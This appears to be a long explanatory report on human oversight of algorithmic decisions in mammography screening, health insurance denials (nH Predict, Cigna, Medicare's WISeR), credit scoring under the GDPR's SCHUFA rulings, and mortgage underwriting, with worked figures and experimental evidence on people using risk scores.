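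HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% difference that was not statistically significant. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By a rough calculation, numbers that small are consistent with a true effect anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more interval cancers with AI. The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it did.

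Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, it detected 71.1% and 60% of cancers, respectively. Radiologists using AI thus found more cancers without calling back a larger share of healthy women.

The gain in sensitivity probably overstates how many dangerous cancers ordinary screening would have missed. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening in the AI group and about 260 in the other, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Most of the nearly 80 extra cancers found with AI would therefore not have been diagnosed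 during the follow-up period without it. Measuring the AI group's 82 interval cancers against the roughly 355 cancers diagnosed in the other group gives a sensitivity of about 77%, and a gain a little under half the reported one.

Finding the remaining cancers may still have helped. Some would have grown until the next screening, and earlier treatment could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. According to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), interval cancers in the AI group less often had unfavourable characteristics. This suggests that at least some of the extra detections were useful, and longer follow-up could show how many.

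The trial does not separate the effects of the software's two jobs. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers while the loss of second readers caused them to miss a few, or both changes may have helped. The trial also provides no evidence about mammograms that no radiologist reads, because a radiologist read every mammogram in it.

A European certificate now allows that further step. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), the Berlin company Vara announced the first such certificate in September 2026, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Every other examination goes to at least one radiologist, and the certificate does not cover women with symptoms. The certificate is therefore a one-way rule, like the one for mortgage software. The American category for triage software forbids this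 step, since such software may not remove a case from the queue.

In mammography, the one-way rule stops software from diagnosing cancer without a human check but lets it clear women without one. In a hypothetical programme that screens 100,000 women, 700 have cancer, and the software clears 50,000 women, including 14 of those with cancer. Nobody looks at those 14 mammograms. The harm depends on how many of the 14 cancers a radiologist would have found. That number may be small, since a cancer that the software classifies as normal may also look normal to a radiologist. Constantin notes that Vara's own headline study tested a different way of using the system.

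### Can a human check make a strong system worse?

Requiring a doctor to approve every result can add more errors than it removes, especially as software improves. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. A doctor who reviews them can correct the 50 errors but can also introduce new ones in the other 950. If she wrongly overrides 3% of the correct results, she adds about 29 errors, so she has to catch 29 of the 50 to offset them. If the software gets 990 right, the same override rate adds about 30 errors, and she has only 10 to catch.

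This calculation treats all errors as equal, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. A doctor who causes 30 extra scans and catches five cancers might therefore be well worth having. The argument against a human check is strongest where the errors the doctor fixes and the errors the doctor introduces are of the same kind.

Supporters of a human check reply that someone has to answer for the decision, and that a patient can complain about or sue a careless doctor. But the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for results that no doctor has reviewed. Naming a responsible person also does not make the result more accurate, and the same is true of the approvals that Detroit requires from commanding officers. A doctor who has to approve hundreds of results quickly may be blamed for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

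A better reason for keeping the doctor is that some patients differ from those on whom the software was tested. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the participants whom the researchers could not analyse had lenses that were clouded or could not be graded, compared with 10% of the others. A good average result is weak evidence of how the software performs on patients like these. The image-quality check rejected some of them, but it could accept a clear photograph of an unusual patient. A doctor may know about an operation or a rare disease that the software has no information about. The benefit of clinical history in Agarwal's experiment supports this argument.

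The doctor still has to recognise when the software is wrong, and the FDA doubts that this is easy. In April 2026 it refused a petition to conditionally exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. The petition, which the company Harrison.ai supported, included the argument that radiologists would readily detect changes that made the software less safe or effective. According to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA answered that a patient's true condition may become clear only after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. A radiologist may therefore see every result and still not notice that the software has become less reliable. A hospital could detect this by tracking outcomes across thousands of patients.

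Neither clinical trial shows whether doctors improve a strong system. The Swedish researchers compared radiologists with and without software, but did not test the software alone. The IDx-DR researchers did test software alone, but had no group in which doctors could overrule it. Researchers could test the question directly, without putting any woman at risk, on the mammograms that software would clear. Radiologists would keep reading all of them, and researchers would count the cancers the radiologists found and the healthy women they called back.

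## Health insurance: an algorithm may not be the sole ground for refusing care

An American patient's health insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment that a doctor has chosen. Insurers generally cover only care that they judge medically necessary, and they can check this before treatment (called prior authorization), during it, or after the bill arrives. Patients often go without treatment if the insurer refuses beforehand, and a later refusal leaves someone else with the bill.

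### How insurers use predictions

Software can help with each of these checks. It may approve a request that plainly meets the insurer's criteria, flag a claim for a test that does not fit the diagnosis, or forecast how many days of care a patient will need. According to Mondaq, such forecasts are typically based on what happened to earlier patients and on the current patient's condition.

Even an accurate forecast of a patient's stay is a poor reason to stop paying for it. If half of all patients with a certain fracture are ready to leave a nursing home by day 17, a forecast of 17 days is accurate for the group, but an insurer that stopped paying on that day would cut off the other half too early. Someone has to examine the patient or read the recent notes to find out which half the patient is in.

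Insurers can still legitimately use forecasts to choose which nursing home stays to look into, since a home that charges by the day earns more from a longer stay. A forecast used this way is much like an investigative lead.

### Federal and state rules

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Many of them have private coverage through Medicare Advantage plans. A CMS rule that took effect on January 1, 2024, updated the criteria these plans use for coverage decisions, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024). When a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, it must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances, as Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

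In February 2024 CMS sent insurers a memo on what this meant for algorithms. According to the Heart Rhythm Society (2024), an insurer may use an algorithm to assist with a decision but remains responsible for making sure the algorithm follows the rules. The most important limit, quoted by the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, is that an algorithm does not comply if it decides coverage from "a larger data set" rather than from the patient's own history, the doctor's advice or the clinical notes.

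In the memo's example, a length-of-stay forecast alone cannot justify ending care after a hospital stay, and the insurer must reassess the patient's current condition. This is stricter than an ordinary sole-basis rule, because the reassessment produces evidence that does not come from the forecast. However, the person doing the reassessment may already know the forecast. A nurse who expects a patient to leave on day 17 might read an ambiguous note as a sign of recovery.

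California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, covers reviews before, during and after treatment, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). Software also may not delay care on its own, and it must draw on the patient's own clinical information, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The law still lets software help an insurer approve care. Its sponsor was the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, according to the California State Senate. These physicians also have a financial interest in the law, since they can lose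 income when insurers refuse care.

Washington, Texas and Arizona also have laws against refusing care based solely on an AI output, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, so patients in those plans depend mainly on the CMS rule.

### nH Predict

The best-known dispute over length-of-stay forecasts concerns nH Predict, a tool made by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. UnitedHealth's insurance arm is the largest in Medicare Advantage. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

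The lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, allegedly because of the algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on CMS criteria and the plan's terms.

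Internal naviHealth documents suggest that staff had limited freedom to treat the tool as a guide. Potter reports that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a stay forecast at 20 days could differ from the forecast by only about five hours. If it applied to the average stay, staff could keep one patient longer only by discharging others sooner. Either way, staff who thought the forecasts were generally too short could not act on that view without missing the target.

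The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. The 90% covers only appealed denials, so it is not the tool's error rate, although many people have since quoted it as that. If both figures are right, then of every 100,000 patients denied care, 200 appealed and 180 won. Nobody tested the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases were probably the most likely to appeal.

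In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't depend on appeals, but they don't show that nH Predict caused the rise or that the additional denials were wrong.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. Potter reports that the company has since had to hand over internal information. The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

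### Cigna's batch denials

Requiring a doctor to make each denial changes little if the doctor can sign it without opening the file. Another large insurer, Cigna, is defending a lawsuit over PxDx, a system that flags claims in which the test or procedure does not fit the diagnosis. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors denied these claims in batches, at about one a second. The news organisation ProPublica, which revealed the practice in 2023, put the average at 1.2 seconds per claim. At that speed a doctor could sign 3,000 denials an hour, compared with 12 if the doctor spent five minutes on each file.

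Cigna has answered that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, that it speeds up payment, and that it reviews claims after treatment and so does not keep anyone from getting care. This answer has some merit, because a doctor may have little to judge when a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one. But then the software has in effect made the decision. A patient whose clinic entered the wrong code, or who needed the test for an unusual reason, would benefit from a doctor's review only if the doctor read the file.

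Neither the CMS rule nor SB 1120 sets a minimum time for a review, so an insurer could argue that a doctor who signs a denial within a second has still made the decision. It would be harder to argue that the doctor had considered the patient's own medical history, as required, because no doctor can read one in that time.

### Medicare's own trial

In January 2026 CMS began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). It runs in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly and has rarely required approval in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes it as one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the programme's history.

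Six private companies each cover one state (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas or Washington). They review services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can treat the patient without asking the company first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A refusal "cannot be performed solely by technology", according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, so a licensed clinician must review each one. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) allows a doctor to resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A formal appeal is riskier because the doctor must first provide the service and have Medicare refuse the claim.

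The companies earn money from refusals. For each refused request that qualifies, CMS pays:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient receives the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already refusing as unnecessary in 2025, and it keeps companies from profiting from those earlier savings. For example, if the benchmark were $10,000 and the discount 10%, a company would earn $2,250 for a refusal, before the quality adjustment, and nothing for an approval.

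CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the scheme discourages wrongful refusals, because a company loses its payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, and must pay to review each new attempt. But this works only if somebody challenges the refusal. If doctors successfully challenged 40% of the wrongful refusals in the example, the company would still earn an average of $1,350 per wrongful refusal, before the cost of reviews. EFF, which obtained about 1,000 pages of WISeR records through a lawsuit, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, or at most $225 in the example. The possibility that CMS will withhold all payment or end a company's contract is probably a stronger deterrent. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no such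 financial incentive to refuse.

Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians' review was more than a formality. About 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed initially (22 of every 38), which means the first stage held up many requests that deserved approval. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage are often higher, above 90%, but WISeR covers services that CMS chose because it suspected waste.

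In Washington, Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". Some of the denied services may well have been unnecessary, and needless injections and implants can hurt patients. The released letters do not show whether anyone lost care they needed.

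The evidence of delay is clearer. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. In February, New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. It took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Washington hospitals told their state association in April that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks, Hanson reports. At one large hospital system there, answers took 15 to 20 days on average, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*.

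WISeR requires human review only for refusals, so it does not help a patient whose request is still waiting for a decision. SB 1120 is broader because it also bars software from delaying care on its own. Neither can prevent a backlog caused by having too few clinicians to review requests.

Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The one-way rule allowed this. Patients were safe from wrongful refusals in the meantime, but the review could not catch any waste.

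In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal of WISeR. A House committee has approved a ban on funding WISeR, but Congress has not passed it. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on December 11, 2026.

### How to tell whether clinicians decide

A clinician's signature on a denial does not prove that the clinician reviewed the case. The time spent on each case is better evidence, especially the shortest times, since a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide thousands that took one second. A quick review can be enough when the plan never covers the requested service, but a few seconds is almost certainly too short to judge whether an elderly patient can safely go home.

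Auditors also need to know how often clinicians depart from the software's recommendation, so insurers must record both the recommendation and the clinician's decision. A clinician who agrees 98% of the time may be using excellent software or may not be checking it. To find out which, an insurer could include unannounced test cases in which independent doctors have already found the recommendation wrong. If clinicians agree with the software in those cases too, their agreement in other cases is little evidence that they checked it.

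A separate federal rule required many insurers to publish prior authorization figures, such as approval rates and turnaround times, by March 31, 2026, according to Artificer Health. The figures do not include how long a clinician looked at a case or what the software recommended.

Reversals on appeal can reveal bad denials, but not how many there are. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Potter reports that patients or doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. That is at least 300,000 reversals, although some probably followed new documents the insurer had not seen. About 2.8 million denials were never appealed.

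An auditor could draw a random sample of those unchallenged denials and have independent clinicians judge them from the patients' records, without seeing what the software recommended. If they found 60 wrong denials among 400, the estimated error rate would be 15%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. Across 2.8 million denials, that would mean about 420,000 wrongly refused requests that appeals had not revealed.

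## Credit scores and automated lending decisions

Consumer credit decisions often involve two companies. A credit agency calculates a score, and a bank, phone company or landlord uses it to decide whether to offer a contract. If the applicant is refused, the agency can say it only supplied a number, and the company that refused usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score. By contrast, a patient whose insurer uses software to forecast recovery knows which company to challenge, because the insurer also decides whether to keep paying.

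A credit score estimates how likely a person is to pay what they owe. A credit agency compares the person with people who have similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as they did. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a German consumer applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018, and SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave the lender a score of 85.96%. The lender considered this a high risk and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no negative payment history on file. If the score is a probability of payment, about 86 of every 100 such applicants would have paid. Refusing all 100 can still make commercial sense, because one default may cost a lender more than it earns from several loans that are repaid.

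### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

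The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

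The Court rejected this division of labour. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court applied the words "based solely on automated processing" to SCHUFA's calculation, which involved no human, and not to the bank's decision. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee looks at the file and signs the refusal. Under an ordinary sole-basis rule, a little extra evidence would have been enough to take the score outside the rule.

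The Court was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The Court therefore looked at how the bank used the score. If a low score nearly always leads the bank to refuse the loan, the score counts as a decision, even if SCHUFA calls it preparatory or non-binding.

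Article 22 is a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of its exceptions for any score that proved decisive. The German court doubted that existing national law provided an exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### What counts as drawing "strongly" on a score

The Court did not say how much influence counts as strong. Its judgment also describes the score as playing a "determining role", which sounds more demanding, and the Court relied on a finding about how often low scores lead to refusals. That rate does not settle how much the score influenced the decisions. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank, which refuses 950 of them. If 600 of the 950 also had too little income for the loan, the score changed the result for at most 350 people. If only 50 of them did, it could have changed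 the result for 900. The refusal rate is 95% in both cases, so to tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to rerun the applications with a better score and everything else unchanged.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed about what an applicant had to prove. A regional court in Leipzig accepted an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. Bayreuth's regional court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the applicant €3,000. A court in Bamberg awarded €1,000. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three rulings. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich instead required specific evidence about the individual refusal.

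The Nuremberg court (OLG Nürnberg) set out its position in a preliminary order, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). SCHUFA had told three lenders that the claimant was a very critical risk, with a probability of payment of 1.93% or 3.92%. But he also had two recorded payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors. For two of the refusals he complained about, SCHUFA said it had sent the lender only those records, without a score. The court thought that lenders would give more weight to facts about the claimant himself than to a statistical estimate, and that income matters even more for most loans.

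This is a fair point about that claimant, whom a careful lender might well have refused without a score. It applies less well to an applicant like the one who wanted €5,000, whose file showed no missed payments that could explain the refusal.

The Nuremberg court also relied on SCHUFA's contracts, which forbid clients to base a decision exclusively on the score. It held that SCHUFA may trust its clients to comply unless it learns of a reason to doubt them. The clause is a status rule that one company imposes on another, and SCHUFA has little opportunity to see whether clients follow it. The court observed that SCHUFA knows no more about its clients' decisions than the applicant does. This lack of knowledge is a good reason not to hold SCHUFA responsible for everything a bank does, but it also makes the clause weak evidence of how banks use the score.

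PayTechLaw advises banks that want to stay outside Article 22 not to treat a low score as a sufficient reason for refusal, and to document a broader assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role. The bank may also need to document human involvement. According to OLG Nürnberg, a human reviewer must have the information and competence to take responsibility for the decision, but needs to pick out only the implausible results. A bank could therefore let most automated refusals through without anyone studying them, and a mistaken refusal that looks plausible would probably stand.

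### A presumption in favour of the applicant

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on October 21, 2026, that courts are to presume a SCHUFA score was decisive if a company refuses a contract soon after receiving it, according to the lawyer Hubrig (2026) in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. She calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Applicants no longer have to obtain a bank's internal documents to show what caused the refusal.

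The presumption sensibly addresses the problem of proof, because the applicant is least able to find out how the bank decided. It may be harder to apply when SCHUFA sends a score and a record of unpaid debts together, because timing cannot show which one the bank relied on.

The same rulings limited what people can find out before anything goes wrong. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that in one of the cases, a man received a letter with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over 12 months. His probability of payment ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in scores sent to the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. An agency may adjust a score for the type of transaction, which could account for some of the difference, but he had no way to check. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) points out that the table did include rating levels and the risk that SCHUFA associated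 with each type of data.

A higher court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted its criteria. The Federal Court of Justice overturned part of that decision and sent four cases back for a new hearing. Hubrig explains that a person can demand a fuller account of the calculation only after suffering a concrete disadvantage, such as losing a loan or a flat. She objects that this turns a right to information into a way of limiting damage afterwards. The objection is strongest for housing, because the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by the time an applicant discovers an error in the score.

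Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been introducing a new score based on 12 criteria, which it presents as more transparent. This could help people spot errors before they apply for credit, but even a formula that everyone understands does not show how heavily a particular bank relies on the score.

Austrian courts use a similar test. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), repeated that profiling is itself an automated decision when it decisively guides what another company does and significantly affects the person.

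### How much the agency must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

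The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her, but need not hand over its algorithm. cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that an agency can be required to give any information it claims is a trade secret to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. An agency therefore can't avoid scrutiny by invoking secrecy, as SCHUFA had tried to do.

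An applicant rarely needs the whole formula. If an agency discloses that the score would have passed without a debt of €800, the applicant can check whether the debt exists. The judgment suggests that showing how different data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation.

OLG Nürnberg read the judgment narrowly. It found that SCHUFA had done enough by disclosing what data it held and whether each type had counted for or against the claimant. It reasoned that the formula would not help him because he would not know exactly what SCHUFA had entered into it. But an agency could disclose both the formula and the inputs. The court also held that the formula is a trade secret, and that disclosing it would harm SCHUFA much more than it would help the claimant. This reason is more persuasive, though it does not rule out explaining one person's result in more detail.

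### A right to human intervention, and a plan to rewrite Article 22

Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can ask a lender for human intervention if its assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They do not have to show that the software decided the case, or even that it had much influence. Human intervention includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The rules apply from November 20, 2026.

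Consumers exercise this right against the lender, which may still know little about how an agency produced the score. The right also covers only credit agreements, so it would not normally help someone who, like the Austrian customer, was refused an ordinary phone contract. Consumers must also request the review themselves, and many may not. In Medicare Advantage, most people who were refused care never appealed, and a person refused a small loan may have even less reason to seek a review when they can easily apply to another lender online.

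A reviewer at a bank has more than the credit score to review, because lenders must also consider factors such as income and expenses. A payslip does not derive from the score, so it can serve as independent evidence. But PayTechLaw notes that neither the directive nor the German law implementing it specifies how much weight a lender must give these factors, a gap that matters most for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases.

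Germany also introduced a new scoring provision on November 20, intended to provide the national authorisation that the SCHUFA judgment requires. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported that aim but argued that the February draft still left legal uncertainty. It objected in particular to an outright ban on using address data. The older law allowed agencies to use addresses alongside other data. An address may help predict defaults, but using it also means that a person's neighbours can affect their score.

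The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change Article 22 itself. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them, and specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify automatic refusals, since a human can almost always assess a loan application. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, so protection would depend more on how many of them used it.

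### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies whether a human or a machine refuses the loan. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The regulation states that saying the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

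To explain a refusal, a lender that uses a points-based score has to work out which factors lowered the applicant's total. One method described in the official commentary on Regulation B is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 35 points for length of credit history and 30 for low card balances. An applicant who received 10 and 25 fell short by 25 points and 5 points respectively, so the main reason for refusal would be a short credit history.

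The lender must report the factors that actually counted in its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, confirmed in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms are not exempt. In November 2025 it proposed narrowing other parts of the regulation, mainly by removing liability for lending policies that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The proposal did not remove the duty to give reasons.

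The American rule entitles applicants to reasons whether or not the score was decisive, so they avoid the question that divided the German courts. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of credit history" may be all that a person learns. The rule also does not limit how much the score may count. A lender can refuse everyone below a cutoff without human review, provided it gives each of them accurate reasons.

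### The one-way rule for insured mortgages

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against losses when borrowers default on mortgages it covers, and it sets the terms on which lenders may use its scorecard, called TOTAL. Lenders run applications through underwriting software that includes the scorecard, which returns either "accept" or "refer". "Refer" means that an underwriter must assess the application by hand. FHA policy forbids lenders to reject an applicant solely because of the scorecard's risk assessment.

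An "accept" spares the applicant most of that assessment, but the lender still has to verify the information. The lender must change an "accept" to a "refer" in some cases, such as when the applicant had a bankruptcy discharged within the previous two years. These overrides follow a fixed rule rather than an underwriter's impression.

A bank that uses a low credit score as a knock-out criterion can reject an applicant on the score alone, but a high score doesn't guarantee a loan. This one-way rule is the opposite of the FHA's, which protects people whom a statistical model describes badly, such as someone who has always paid rent on time but has never had a credit card.

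A "refer" can still reduce an applicant's chances, because manual underwriting applies stricter rules. Under the handbook as it stood in 2025, manual underwriting required compensating factors, such as substantial savings, when monthly debt payments exceeded 43% of income, while the scorecard could accept higher ratios without them. An applicant who earns $6,000 a month and has debt payments of $2,700, or 45%, might therefore get a loan after an "accept" but not after a "refer". Manual review also costs the lender more, and a lender that would rather avoid it has little incentive to look hard for reasons to approve.

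### What happens when lenders use their own judgment

Outsiders can't easily measure how often mortgage lenders depart from the software's recommendations. Most lenders have to report their applications and the software's recommendations to the government, but the public version of the data omits the recommendations and the applicants' credit scores.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used confidential mortgage data for 2018 and 2019 to compare lenders' decisions with the recommendations of underwriting software that did not use race. The software was less likely to recommend approval for Black and Hispanic applicants, largely because they tended to have lower credit scores and higher debts relative to income or property value. These and other recorded differences explained most of the gap in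 refusal rates. A gap of one to two percentage points remained between otherwise similar applicants, and the researchers attributed at least some of it to risks missing from their data.

Lenders' discretion therefore seems to have added little to the racial gap that the software alone would have produced in those years. Even so, one percentage point is 10,000 extra refusals per million applications. The comparison also takes credit scores as given. If past discrimination left a family with less wealth and a worse score, treating everyone with that score alike preserves the disadvantage.

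The industry defends automation by arguing that human discretion lets bias and inconsistency back in. A randomised experiment at an American car lender supports the claim about inconsistency. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams found in *Rise of the Machines* that loans underwritten by software earned about 10% more than loans underwritten by people, with fewer defaults. But the experiment tested replacing underwriters, not letting them correct the software's worst mistakes. Higher profits for a lender also don't show that it treated applicants more fairly.

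Consumer advocates reply that a score can be consistently wrong about the same people. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A more sophisticated model can't fully make up for the missing information, but a person who asks for rent receipts might. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) emphasises the right to human review and to contest the result when a score decides whether someone gets a contract.

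Both sides have a point, and the one-way rule only partly reconciles them. Suppose software refers 100 white and 100 Black applicants with equally good cases for manual review, and underwriters approve 30 of the white applicants but only 20 of the Black ones. Nobody is worse off than if the software's "refer" had been a final refusal, but the underwriters have created a racial gap that the software did not. Sentencing in Virginia carried a similar risk because judges there could be lenient selectively. A lender could detect the problem by recording why it approved or refused each referred applicant and comparing applicants with similar files.

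## What makes a limit hold: experiments, enforcement and an older comparison

Most status rules rely on a person, such as a loan underwriter, judge, doctor or detective, to catch the software's mistakes. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials are free to reject its advice, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful. All three approaches assume that officials can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

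Green concludes that the evidence does not support this assumption. He also argues that oversight policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. Yet human review is becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, from a White House framework to state bills, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

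### Experiments on people who use risk scores

Some of the evidence comes from experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen of Harvard University. In one, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), people who saw a risk score raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

A later experiment tested whether people use a score better if they receive it in a different way. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 1,156 members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Another 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated the risk for each, in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers knew what had happened in every case and paid more for accurate predictions. They divided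 participants at random into six groups, which:

- saw only the profile;
- also saw the algorithm's prediction;
- found the algorithm's prediction already filled in as their answer, which they could change;
- made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's and answered again;
- saw the algorithm's prediction with the facts that had most raised or lowered it;
- saw the algorithm's prediction and, after each answer, learned what the person had actually done.

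Seeing the algorithm's prediction made people more accurate in every group except the one that learned the outcomes. Those who made their own prediction first were the most accurate, for both defendants and borrowers. But no group relied more on the algorithm when it was more accurate, and people could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own well.

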